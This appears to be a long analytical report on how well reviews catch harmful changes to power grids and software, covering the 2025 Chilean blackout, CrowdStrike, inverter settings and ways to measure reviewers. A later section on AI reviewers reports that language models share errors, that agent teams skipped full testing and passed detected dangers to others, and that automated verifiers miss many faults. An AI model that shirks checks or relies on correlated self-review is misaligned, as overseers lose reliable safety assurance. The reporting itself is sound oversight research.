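| 15:13 | InterChile's staff restart a controller in the communications equipment |
| 15:15:41 | The main protection resynchronises and trips both circuits |
| 1.6 seconds later | The parallel 220 kV lines have tripped, splitting the grid in two |
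| About 5 seconds after the split | The southern part collapses |
| About 4 minutes after the split | The northern part collapses |

All 11,066 MW of demand lost supply. InterChile had not told the national dispatch centre about the 15:13 restart and had no work permit for it. The Coordinator wrote to the regulator that the staff were "on site", according to AméricaEconomía's *ISA InterChile caused a mega-outage with an uninformed maneuver* (2025), so this was probably not strictly a remote update. It still resembles one because people working on a communications link changed how protection behaved at both ends of a major line without the dispatchers' knowledge.

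The relays on this line use differential protection, which compares the current at the two ends. On a healthy line, nearly all the current that enters at one end leaves at the other. If 1,000 A enters and only 300 A leaves, the missing 700 A is probably escaping through a fault, and the relays disconnect the line. Each relay depends on the communications channel for the other's measurements.

With 1,800 MW shared equally, each circuit carried about 900 MW. At the nominal voltage, and ignoring reactive power, the current is:

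900 MW ÷ (√3 × 500 kV) ≈ 1,040 A

The relays recorded slightly less, about 990 A, because the voltage was around 517 kV. If a relay counted a missing measurement from the far end as zero, it would calculate a difference of about 1,000 A and treat the normal load as a fault. To avoid this, the relay switches off its differential function when the channel fails. The differential function in InterChile's main relays had been off since the module failed, while a second set of relays protected the line through the backup channel.

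The failure study points to badly synchronised measurements rather than a missing one. Alternating current reverses direction many times a second, so the relays must compare measurements taken at the same instant. If one set is late, two equal currents appear to differ by:

apparent difference = 2 × current × sin(180° × frequency × timing error)

Chile's grid runs at 50 hertz. When the line carries 990 A, a timing error of one millisecond produces an apparent difference of about 310 A, and an error of five milliseconds produces 1,400 A, more than the line is carrying. At 300 A, the one-millisecond error would produce just 94 A. Real relays adjust their sensitivity to allow for some errors, so these figures illustrate the danger but are not based on the settings on the Chilean line.

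The relay's manual warns that, without a satellite clock, the relay cannot detect when messages take longer to travel in one direction than in the other, and that a high current can then cause a trip. The Coordinator concludes that InterChile should have resynchronised the relays when the line was lightly loaded.

The recordings are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. Current and voltage were steady beforehand, which rules out a real fault on the line. At the Nueva Pan de Azúcar substation, the differential function became active on both circuits and issued a trip command eight or nine milliseconds later. The relays' earlier values for the difference were zero, but they were flagged "bad quality", so they do not show that the measurements at the two ends matched. A relay at the far end of one circuit opened its breakers because it received a remote trip command, while its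 own differential function was still inactive.

InterChile called the protection's operation unexpected. When the Coordinator issued its study in March 2025, the company had not established the cause and expected to present its conclusions in the second quarter. *Dynamic Behaviour and Instability During the 2025 Chilean Blackout* (Velar, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the trip to the reconnection of the channel, but it is not independent confirmation because all four authors work for the Coordinator.

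### Whether a permit would have stopped it

InterChile maintained that none of its work required the Coordinator's authorisation. It described the analysis, a consultation with the communications equipment manufacturer and the restart as routine diagnostic work on a channel already out of service. Like the "no impact" label at Optus, this description meant that nobody outside the team reviewed the work.

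The Coordinator says that if InterChile had warned of a risk to both circuits, dispatchers would have reduced the flow on the line and the parallel 220 kV lines beforehand, and an unexpected trip would not have spread. The claim is credible because dispatchers already take this precaution when a company reports such a risk.

But it assumes that InterChile would have recognised the risk. A company that thought the restart was routine might have applied for a permit and entered "no risk" on the form. Two hours earlier, the Coordinator had received the report about the failed module and continued normal operation, partly because InterChile had not warned that the protection might act wrongly. A permit would have brought the work to a reviewer, which would have raised r in the product r × d × b. It would have raised d, the chance of recognising the harm, only if the reviewer had asked what the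 relays would do when the channel came back.

InterChile could have asked the relays' manufacturer that question. The Coordinator notes that InterChile consulted the maker of the communications equipment but not the maker of the relays. Both companies needed to be involved, because the change was harmless to the communications equipment but dangerous to the protection that relied on it.

The Coordinator also says that InterChile should have asked to disconnect the relays' trip outputs before resynchronising them. If the relays had then wrongly detected a fault, they would not have opened any breakers, and the second set would still have protected the line. Staff could have reconnected the outputs after checking that the measurements from both ends agreed. This precaution would have worked even if everyone involved had misjudged the risk, so it is a good example for supporters of fixed limits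 and independent protection.

### Settings that failed after the line tripped

*Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025* (Velar, 2025), a presentation by one of the Coordinator's managers, includes simulations in which the southern part of the grid survives the loss of the line if all protection works correctly. During the actual blackout, 1,450 MW of generation disconnected earlier than expected. The Coordinator afterwards told owners to correct the settings responsible.

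The automatic disconnection of customers also worked poorly. In some areas, the local networks contained so many small power plants that cutting them off removed more generation than demand. The failure study puts the resulting loss of generation at 83.5 MW, when the grid was already severely short of power. Those areas may have been suitable for disconnection when they were first chosen, since a network that draws power from the grid can become a net producer as people build solar plants on it. The disconnection setting then has the opposite effect, but because nobody has changed the setting, no change request prompts anyone to review it.

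The Coordinator has an interest in stressing other companies' failures, because the regulator fined five members of the Coordinator's board, accusing them of letting the line carry 1,800 MW against a reference value of 1,600 MW. Velar's presentation cites simulations in which Chilean universities also found the blackout avoidable, which gives the technical conclusion some outside support.

In November 2026 the Santiago Court of Appeal annulled the fines. 24 Horas' *Apagón del 25F* (2026) reports that the court found the charges unacceptably vague and saw no proof of specific negligence by each board member. One judge dissented because she thought the risks were known. According to Peña (2026), in *Apagón del 25F*, the court considered it unreasonable to blame the board for not acting on a risk nobody had pointed out. CNN Chile reports that the regulator has also fined InterChile. Responsibility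 for compensating customers was still unsettled in late November, when Peña (2026), in *A casi dos años del apagón del 25F, aún no se zanja*, cited one expert's estimate of US$120–140 million.

### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

Software in customers' equipment can also turn a short disturbance into a long one. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London, and several generators disconnected almost at once. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and relays cut off about 1.1 million customers. The network companies restored power to these customers within about 45 minutes, but many rail passengers were stuck for hours.

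About 60 electric trains shut down when the frequency dropped below 49 hertz. They belonged to two related classes that Siemens had built for Govia Thameslink Railway, and they should have tolerated a brief dip to 48.5 hertz. Drivers restarted about half of them. The others ran newer software that locked the train until a technician arrived with a laptop.

The newer version removed a means of recovery that nobody needed in ordinary service. A reviewer could have found the problem only by simulating the dip and then asking a driver to restart the train, because a test that ended with the shutdown would have missed the lock. The grid operator had no part in approving train software, and giving it that role for every large customer would be impractical. But the operator can tell manufacturers which disturbances to expect so that they can test for them.

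The event also exposed old settings at small power plants. Some disconnected because the frequency was changing faster than 0.125 hertz per second, a threshold engineers had chosen to detect when a plant was cut off from the main grid. Britain raised the threshold to 1 hertz per second through a programme that paid owners to alter or replace their protection. It took about three years, largely because the work required visits to so many sites. Enphase's one-day change in Hawaii was much faster, but the British method made it almost impossible for one bad command to affect every plant.

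### Whether installed inverters have the required settings

A system operator may wrongly assume that new inverters follow a changed standard. In Australia, AEMO examined manufacturers' data on small solar and battery systems and found that fewer than half of those installed in early 2022 had the settings that the national standard had required since December 2021.

Much of the trouble arose during installation, when installers selected a region or grid code from a menu. Some menus still offered obsolete options. Like other dormant settings, a wrong selection goes unnoticed in normal operation. If 1,000 MW of new solar capacity had the same error rate, more than 500 MW might respond wrongly to a disturbance.

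Manufacturers improved the results by simplifying their menus and removing old options, and they could correct some existing inverters remotely. AEMO's findings are therefore one of the best arguments for keeping remote access, since sending an electrician to each house would be slow and expensive. They also show how much the operator depends on manufacturers, which supplied the data, caused part of the problem through their menus and could fix it.

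Large solar plants in North America have had similar problems. In August 2016, faults during a California wildfire caused the loss of nearly 1,200 MW of solar generation. Many inverters wrongly calculated that the frequency was below 57 hertz, and their settings made them disconnect within 10 milliseconds. The frequency never came close to that value. A delay of a few seconds would have given the inverters time to get a correct reading.

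NERC issued an alert about such settings in 2017 and another in 2018, after a second fire exposed a different setting that made inverters stop producing current when the voltage dipped. It returned to the subject in 2023 and in May 2025 issued a level 3 alert, its most serious, on the performance and modelling of inverter-based plants. Companies must respond to a level 3 alert and report what they are doing, but the recommended actions are not binding as a reliability standard is. The repeated alerts suggest that telling owners about a bad setting is not enough to remove it from the field. Some plants in Spain also still had settings that differed from the requirements when the grid collapsed in 2025.

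No one can review a change to an inverter's settings without knowing what they were before, and the owner may have trouble finding out. The manufacturer may control access to some parameters, and a contractor may have left the original values in place without recording them.

### What North American rules cover

No single North American standard follows an update from the manufacturer to the device. Several cover parts of the path.

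| Rule | What it brings to a reviewer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-010, on configuration changes | Changes to software, firmware, security patches and open network ports on systems with a high or medium impact rating | Most changes to a threshold within the same software; low-impact systems |
| PRC-027, on coordinating protection | New or revised relay settings that must work together with neighbouring relays during faults | Most inverter control parameters |
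| FAC-002, on new and modified facilities | Changes to a plant that meet the planning coordinator's definition of a "qualified change" | Anything outside that definition |
| CIP-003-9, in force since April 2026 | Suppliers' remote connections to low-impact systems, which owners must be able to identify and switch off | Whether the supplier's change is technically sound |

CIP-010 requires owners to keep a record of the approved configuration, called a baseline, and to authorise changes that deviate from it. The baseline lists the software on a device but not the full set of operating parameters. If an engineer installs new firmware in a relay at a medium-impact substation, the owner has to authorise the change and check that the relay's security controls still work. If the engineer keeps the firmware but changes a voltage threshold from 110% to 101%, the baseline stays the same, although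 this change could do far more harm to the grid.

PRC-027 may cover that gap for some relays. When settings affect a connection between two owners, one must send its proposed settings to the other, and they must resolve any coordination problems before applying them. A second company, with its own knowledge of the network, therefore reviews the change. But the standard concerns how protection responds to faults, so it would not necessarily require the other owner to review an inverter's frequency settings or the restart of a communications module.

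The impact rating is another limitation because it depends mainly on the size and role of each site. A generating plant below 1,500 MW is usually low-impact. A manufacturer might be able to send updates to 200 solar plants of 50 MW each. Every plant would be low-impact on its own, but one faulty update could affect 10,000 MW. Each owner might correctly review the risk to its own plant without anyone reviewing the combined risk.

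Rooftop systems fall outside these standards. NERC has been extending its registration to inverter-based plants with a capacity of at least 20 MVA that connect at 60 kV or more, but a household system is thousands of times smaller. Manufacturers do not have to register just because their servers can connect to the equipment. State regulators and utilities can set conditions for connecting rooftop inverters, as they did in Hawaii and California. But NERC, which is responsible for the reliability of the continent's grid, has no direct authority over a company that could change thousands of megawatts of generation at once.

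### European limits on remote access

European governments have treated remote access to field equipment mainly as a security issue. DNV, a consultancy, warned in a 2025 study for the trade association SolarPower Europe that hostile control of 3,000 MW of inverters could seriously affect the European grid. It found that more than a dozen manufacturers each had remote access to more than that. For comparison, continental Europe keeps enough fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 MW. Some of the association's members would gain from restrictions on the Chinese manufacturers they compete with, but the size of the installed fleets is not in serious dispute.

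Lithuania has gone furthest in restricting foreign remote control. Since May 2025 its law has barred companies from countries it considers security threats, including China, from remotely controlling new solar, wind and battery plants above 100 kW. Owners of existing plants had a further year to comply. In September 2025 the Czech cybersecurity agency warned about equipment that people in China could administer remotely. Operators of critical infrastructure must consider the warning in their risk assessments, but it does not prohibit the equipment. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed powers to restrict high-risk suppliers across the EU's critical sectors, including energy.

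A threshold of 100 kW leaves out most homes. The average Enphase system in Hawaii had a capacity of less than 5 kW, so a law like Lithuania's would not have applied to a typical one, even though the fleet rivalled the state's largest power station. Restrictions based on a supplier's country also do not prevent honest mistakes. A trusted local company can misplace a decimal point as easily as a foreign one, and InterChile's staff were authorised to work on the company's equipment.

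The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers wherever they are based. From December 2027 they will have to fix vulnerabilities in connected products through security updates. Where automatic installation is appropriate, users must be able to turn it off or postpone an update. Manufacturers must also deliver security fixes separately from new functions where this is technically feasible. That separation would be especially useful on a grid, because an owner could accept an urgent fix without also accepting a change in how the equipment responds to low voltage. The right to postpone is less useful to households, which have no way to judge a security fix or a new function.

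A utility could instead require manufacturers to send updates through a server they do not control, which would release each file only after the plant owner or network company had approved it. The reviewer would then have real power to refuse an update, which was missing in Hawaii, and remote corrections would still be fast. For rooftop systems, the network company is the more realistic reviewer, since it knows the required settings and would bear some of the consequences of a mistake. It would need staff who understand many manufacturers' products, and a faster route for security fixes that cannot wait for a full engineering review. Changes to voltage and frequency settings should not be allowed through that route.

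## Is an automated review an independent check?

If a utility released inverter updates through its own server, it would receive more files than its engineers could read closely, so programs would have to do much of the checking. But a program can detect only certain kinds of mistakes, and it may be based on the same data or misunderstanding as the update it is checking.

### Kinds of automated review

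| Kind of review | How it works | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and range check | Compares each value with a permitted type and range | Missing fields, many misplaced decimal points | Permitted values that are wrong for the site |
| Simulation | Calculates how a model of the grid would respond to the change | Overloads and bad voltages in the cases it runs | Errors in the model, cases nobody included |
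| Anomaly detection | Compares values with one another or with past patterns | Large inconsistencies, unusual values | Small errors, mistakes that have become normal |
| Review by a language model | Reads the proposal and the documents that support it | Contradictions, some missing steps | Points that it and the proposer both misunderstand |

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tested a format and range check and a simulation on the same 1,000 commands for a small test grid. The commands included opening lines, changing generators' output and disconnecting customers, and 461 of them were unsafe. The format and range check let all 461 through because each was correctly formatted and used permitted values. The simulation stopped all 461 without blocking any safe commands.

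That perfect score means little, because Rafy had used the same grid model to decide which commands were unsafe. In a more informative test, he made the model differ from the grid. The table gives the share of unsafe commands that the simulation then approved.

| Error in the model | 5% error | 10% error | 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True line ratings are lower than the model's | 10% | 17% | 30% |
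| Demand at each location is wrong by up to this amount | 2% | 4% | 6% |

Errors in demand did less harm because some were too high and others too low, so they partly cancelled out. The errors in the ratings were all in the same direction. A utility that forgot to replace its winter line ratings with lower summer ones would have this more dangerous kind of error.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches computers for signs of an attack, and it sends new detection rules to its customers' machines over the internet. Part of the software runs in the core of the Windows operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how a faulty rule got through:

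1. In February 2024 the company introduced a template for a new type of rule. The template's definition listed 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied values for only 20.
2. Testers used rules with a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never looked for the missing value. The first rules sent to customers also had a wildcard there, and they worked.
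3. On 19 July the company sent out two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field.
4. A program called the Content Validator compared the rules with the template's definition and passed them.
5. Customers' computers tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list and crashed.

Engineers wrote the rules in a tool that took its fields from the same definitions file as the validator. Both therefore used the wrong number of fields, so comparing a rule with the definition could not have revealed the mistake. In the product r × d × b, r was 1 because every file reached the validator, but d was zero for this fault.

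Loading the new rules into the real software on a test machine would have been a more independent check. CrowdStrike had run such a test in March, but with a rule designed to match any value, and it did not repeat the test for each later rule. A grid operator would make the equivalent mistake by checking inverter parameters against the manufacturer's data sheet without loading them into an inverter.

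The faulty file went to all online machines with the affected software version because CrowdStrike treated its detection rules as configuration data, not code. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions of the software went first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules had to keep up with new threats, so CrowdStrike released them without these stages and customers could not delay them. The company relied on the March test, the validator and the success of earlier rules. The North American standard CIP-010 makes a similar distinction by covering new firmware in a relay but not most changes to the relay's thresholds.

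CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Staff had to repair each crashed computer by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues probed American hospitals' networks from outside and detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals for which they had data (*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, 2025). Most of the affected services recovered within six hours, but some took more than two days. Five days after the outage, the insurance company Parametrix estimated the direct losses of America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion (*CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion*, 2024).

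CrowdStrike has since made its build tools compare the number of fields defined with the number supplied, and it now tests every new rule in the real software. Another fix stops the software from reading past the end of the list, even when a rule would otherwise make it do so. Supporters of fixed limits could fairly point out that this fix would have prevented the crashes even with the faulty validator.

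### The arithmetic of shared error

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share p of harmful changes. If their misses are unrelated, both miss a share p². To allow for shared mistakes, give a reviewer a score of 1 for each miss and 0 for each catch. The variance of each reviewer's score is p(1 − p), and the correlation ρ between the two scores is:

ρ = (chance that both miss − p²) ÷ p(1 − p)

Rearranging gives:

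chance that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each reviewer misses one harmful change in ten, the results are as follows.

| Correlation ρ | Both miss | Missed by both, per 1,000 harmful changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.5, an analyst who assumed independence would underestimate the number of missed changes by a factor of 5.5. Dividing the formula by p gives p + ρ(1 − p), the chance that one reviewer misses a change the other has missed. If the correlation is positive, this chance can't fall below ρ. So with a correlation of 0.5, adding an equally good reviewer can at best halve the number of harmful changes that get through, however accurate the two are.

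Making reviewers more different can therefore help more than making them more accurate. Halving each reviewer's miss rate from 10% to 5% lowers the share that both miss from 5.5% to 2.6%. Keeping the miss rate at 10% but cutting the correlation between their misses to 0.1 lowers it to 1.9%.

Two reviewers that share no data can still miss the same harmful changes, because some faults are harder to see. Suppose 90% of harmful changes are easy to spot and each reviewer misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each reviewer misses 82% of them. Each reviewer then misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both reviewers miss the same 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.8% of harmful changes, a correlation of 0.64 between their errors.

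Some designers of critical software have tried to get independent checks by having separate teams write versions of the same program and comparing the outputs. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Xia's *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) notes that, in experiments, such programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that has to be extremely reliable.

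### What two checks on a grid may share

Most obviously, two grid programs may share a network model. If the model's rating for a line is too high, the program that proposes a plan and the simulation that checks it will both treat an overload as spare capacity. Programs also commonly share sensor data, and one faulty meter can distort the state estimate that many of them use. A shared vendor can cause the same problem, because a manufacturer that has misread a standard may build the mistake into both the inverter and the tool that verifies the inverter's settings.

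Xia measured how much wrong records weaken a simulation check. The simulated local network had 26 solar installations whose output the operator had limited. The check assessed requests for groups of them to produce more, and had to reject any that would push the voltage above 105% of its nominal value. It approved 3% of unsafe requests when the records were correct, and 42% when they placed one installation on the wrong phase of the three-phase network.

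To improve the check, Xia also used voltage readings from up to four customers' smart meters. The program added the predicted rise to each reading and rejected the request if any total exceeded the limit. Unsafe approvals fell only to 28%, partly because the records of the meters' locations, which were needed to interpret the readings, used the same phase labels.

Xia also tried a trial step, in which the operator releases a quarter or half of the requested power and compares the measured rise in voltage with the prediction. Suppose the voltage is 103.5% and the model predicts that the full request will raise it to 104.5%. Half the request should then add 0.5 points. If the meters show a rise of 0.9 points, the model is wrong and the full request would raise the voltage to about 105.3%. The table shows the share of unsafe requests that each version of the check approved.

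| Error in the records | Simulation with shared records | With meter readings and a trial step |
|---|---|---|
| Solar installation on the wrong phase | 42% | 12% |
| Line impedance higher than recorded | 24% | 10% |
| Voltage control recorded as on, but off | 12% | 3% |
| Transformer tap recorded one step too low | 14% | 1% |
| Network switches recorded in the wrong position | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row are the result of anomaly detection, which flagged that the measurements could not fit the recorded layout. Without it, the simulation approved 44% of unsafe requests. However, anomaly detection also made the check reject every safe request, and would have continued to do so until someone corrected the record. Smaller errors, such as one wrong phase label, caused too little inconsistency to be flagged.

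When the records were right, the check with the extra evidence rejected 22% of safe requests, compared with 3% for the simulation alone. Xia deliberately placed all the requests close to the voltage limit, so ordinary requests would probably cause fewer errors of both kinds.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model that reviews a utility's proposals may share the mistakes of the model that wrote them, even if the two models come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set, compared with 33% for random choice, and 42% of the time on the second, compared with 13%.

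Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for shared company and design. More accurate models may therefore be less independent as reviewers of one another.

The correlation ρ describes how often two reviewers fail on the same case, while these percentages from Kim and colleagues measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Their measure matters when a reviewer works out its own answer and compares it with the proposal. If both models get the same 100 questions wrong, such a reviewer would approve 60 wrong answers at the higher rate of agreement, and 33 if they agreed only by chance. In a test of this arrangement, models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves. A switching plan can go wrong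 in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so identical mistakes may be rarer on a grid.

How AI agents divide their work also affects how well they check it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had agents write software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to meet both targets. Some runs used a single agent and others used a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model.

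The teams' software caught fewer sepsis cases. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, about 35 with two others, and at most about 5 with the two least capable. But the gap did not always grow with capability, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, on a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation.

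Srinivasan and colleagues found that adding reviewers did not reliably help. They tried review by dedicated reviewers, by fellow programmers and by the manager, and they tried telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, and when they found a danger they were more likely to leave it to someone else. Differences in testing, finding and fixing problems accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but the link was weaker on the recommender task.

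The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The study covers only one company's models, and some of the gap reflects a different choice between two conflicting goals. But its finding about divided responsibility fits the 2025 blackout in Chile, where restarting a controller was harmless to the communications equipment but dangerous to the relays that depended on it. Two agents could each be right to approve their own half of that work and still miss the danger.

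Automated checkers of agents' work also make many errors. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports on a verifier that rejected 83 of 137 wrong results on retail tasks (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). Of the 130 results it did not reject, 54 were wrong. *VerifierBench* (2026) examines checking programs written by language models. In one batch of 222 programs, about a third rejected every case, right or wrong. Staff would soon notice a checker that blocked all their work, but they might just switch it off.

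### Tests on power-system tasks

Most designs for grid agents leave the calculations to a conventional simulator. In *Grid-Agent* (2025), one agent applies a plan to a simulated copy of the network and another checks that the original problem is gone and no new one has appeared. If the plan has not helped, the system undoes it. This is a sensible way to catch an agent's poor reasoning, but if the copy has the wrong line ratings, both agents will use them.

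A separate checking layer can make a large difference. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes an assistant for a simulated version of the Greek transmission grid. Its language model can only select approved analysis tools and supply their inputs, and a separate layer enforces the rules. Without that layer, only 39.2% of the model's answers contained numbers that the simulator supported.

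An agent with a simulator still has to choose the right analysis to run. *Grid-Mind* (2026) reports that an agent for studying new grid connections chose the right tool in 42 of 50 scenarios (84%). A correct calculation with the wrong tool may look just as convincing.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can find dangerous combinations of failures. The test grid had 1,035 possible pairs of line failures, and each agent could simulate 80 of them before reporting the 20 it judged worst. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that newer ones now outperform, found 30% of the 20 worst pairs on average. Choosing pairs at random found 8%, and a simple rule that selected the lines already carrying the heaviest loads found 52%.

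GPT-5.5 had simulated every pair it reported, so its report contained no unsupported claims. But the report left out most of the worst pairs because GPT-5.5 had never simulated them. A reviewer who checked only that each number in the report matched a simulation would have approved it. To find the missing pairs, the reviewer would have had to choose some pairs independently, for example with the simple rule.

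### When a separate simulator can catch what people miss

Supporters of automated validation can reply that human reviewers also rely on shared data. An engineer who checks a switching plan against the same database won't notice a wrong line rating either, and can't work through thousands of possible failures. A simulator with separate data could catch both the wrong rating and the failures the engineer missed. Xia's results support this reply, since extra meter readings and a trial step cut unsafe approvals under wrong phase labels from 42% to 12%, even though no one corrected the records.

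The data have to be separate all the way back to their source. Two databases count as one if a technician copied the line ratings from the first into the second. A field inspection or the manufacturer's certificate would be better evidence of a line rating. For the state of the grid, better evidence would be a reading from a meter whose location someone had verified on site.

The simulation also has to include the conditions in which a setting matters, such as the repeated voltage dips in South Australia in 2016. Rogers's audit process failed to flag the deletion of a filter, which shows that a review can run as intended without checking for the relevant danger. Tests of software changes should use the device itself, because a model of the device may be based on the same misunderstanding as the change.

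Finally, the simulator's rejections have to stop the change, and false ones must be rare enough for staff to investigate every rejection properly. If a utility proposes 200 changes a week, of which two are harmful, a simulator that wrongly rejects 22% of good changes would produce about 44 false alarms. Spending an hour on each would take more than one engineer's working week. The utility could reduce this load by reserving the strictest checks for high-risk changes.

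A person and a program probably share fewer blind spots than two programs with the same data, because the person may know things that aren't in the database. None of these studies measured the correlation between a person's errors and a program's, but it would almost certainly rise if the engineer saw the program's verdict first, given how readily Skitka's students followed wrong instructions. Engineers should therefore record their own judgement of a high-risk change before they open the simulator's result.

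## How to test whether a review step catches anything

An engineer who records a judgement before seeing the simulator's result also leaves evidence of how good that judgement was. A utility could collect this evidence to measure r, d and b instead of assuming them.

### Why a low rejection rate proves little

The share of changes that reviewers reject is the easiest figure to obtain, but it doesn't show how many harmful changes they miss. Suppose two utilities each review 1,000 changes and reject five. At the first, only five changes were harmful and the reviewers caught them all. At the second, 50 were harmful and 45 went ahead. Both utilities have a rejection rate of 0.5%, but d, the share of harmful changes caught, is 1 at the first and 0.1 at the second.

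Research on airport security avoids this confusion by separating four outcomes, set out in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*. A screener may stop a dangerous bag (a hit) or let it through (a miss), and may stop a harmless bag (a false alarm) or let it through (called a correct rejection, even though the bag passes). A utility's rejection rate combines hits with false alarms and leaves out misses, which the utility most needs to know about.

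### Measures from ordinary records

A better approach is to trace each change that turned out to be harmful back through the review process. These invented figures cover two years at one utility.

| Stage | Harmful changes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Identified by the utility | 40 | |
| Reached a reviewer | 26 | r = 26/40 = 0.65 |
| Recognised as harmful | 16 | d = 16/26 = 0.62 |
| Blocked before doing damage | 12 | b = 12/16 = 0.75 |

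Review stopped 12 of the 40 changes, or 30%. The largest group it missed was the 14 changes that skipped review, so the utility should look at its risk labels and emergency procedures before it retrains anyone. North American owners already have to follow up each misoperation of their protection systems, and could also record whether anyone had reviewed the setting that caused it.

These estimates are probably too favourable, because the table omits wrong settings that nobody has discovered. If reviewers had also approved 20 of these, d would be 16/46, or 0.35, and review would have stopped only 20% of harmful changes.

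The time spent on each review is also informative. The participant in PNNL's control room pilot took eight minutes on average to solve a problem himself. An operator who approves plans of similar difficulty in 20 seconds can't have solved the problems independently. A long review proves much less, since the operator may have left the window open while doing something else.

The utility can also give a sample of past changes to a second engineer who doesn't know what the first one decided. The second engineer simulates the rejected changes to see whether they would have done harm, and checks the accepted ones for harm that the first review missed. This takes many hours when errors are rare. If the engineer spends four hours on each of 200 accepted changes and finds two harmful ones, the utility has used 800 hours to learn that the error rate is probably between 0.3% and 3.6%.

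### False threats at airports

Airports have the same problem, since screeners almost never see a real bomb. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of weapons and explosives into the images of passengers' baggage. The software records whether the screener spots each one and gives feedback. It also makes threats appear more often, which matters because people miss a larger share of the things they rarely find. At many European airports, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

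In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report that earlier studies found hit rates of about 80% and 90%. The rate was 88% at the airport they studied. They asked 51 professional screeners to judge 600 of the projected threat images, and the screeners found 34% unrealistic. In some, the weapon appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a threat where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

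Unrealistic threats are generally easier to spot, so Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates the share of real threats screeners would catch. They consider the rate more useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on projected threats also tend to do well in certification tests.

Projected images test only whether a screener recognises a threat on the screen, which corresponds to d. Covert tests cover the whole checkpoint. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* that investigators posing as passengers got mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. Roth (2015), the inspector general responsible for the tests, told Congress that they had exposed failures of technology, procedure and human judgement, and that some layers of security were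 "simply missing". In a later round, the failure rate was around 80%, according to a source cited by Fortune (2017).

The 4% success rate in the first round can't be compared directly with the 88% for projected images, because the countries were different and the American investigators were deliberately trying to beat the system. Still, a utility whose engineers recognise most errors on the page could do badly in a test of the whole process, because bad changes may bypass the engineers or go ahead despite their objections.

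### Planting errors in a utility's reviews

A utility could insert deliberate errors into its own reviews. If reviewers catch 45 of 60, the estimate of d is 75%, but 60 tests leave considerable uncertainty. Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval, where c is the share caught, n the number of tests and z = 1.96:

limits = [c + z²/2n ± z√(c(1 − c)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

| Errors caught | Estimate of d | 95% interval |
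|---|---|---|
| 9 of 12 | 75% | 47–91% |
| 45 of 60 | 75% | 63–84% |
| 180 of 240 | 75% | 69–80% |

Twelve tests are too few to distinguish a poor review step from an excellent one, but sixty are enough to reject some claims. The process industries often assume that an operator fails one time in ten, which would require a catch rate of at least 90%. If reviewers catch 45 of 60 errors, the whole confidence interval is below 90%. They would have to catch at least 59 for the lower limit to exceed 90%. The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If the same two engineers review all 60 errors, the results provide little evidence about their colleagues.

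The utility has to count false alarms too, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch all 60 errors. At an airport, a false alarm usually means searching a bag, but on a grid it may delay an urgent repair.

The safest place to run such tests for real-time decisions is a simulator, where trainers can replay a past shift, add faulty recommendations and see which ones the operator accepts. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* mentions a study of 16 radar operators in which researchers instead mixed simulated data into live air traffic data. In a grid control room, false data could provoke a real switching action, and operators who had seen several tests might dismiss a genuine alarm as another one.

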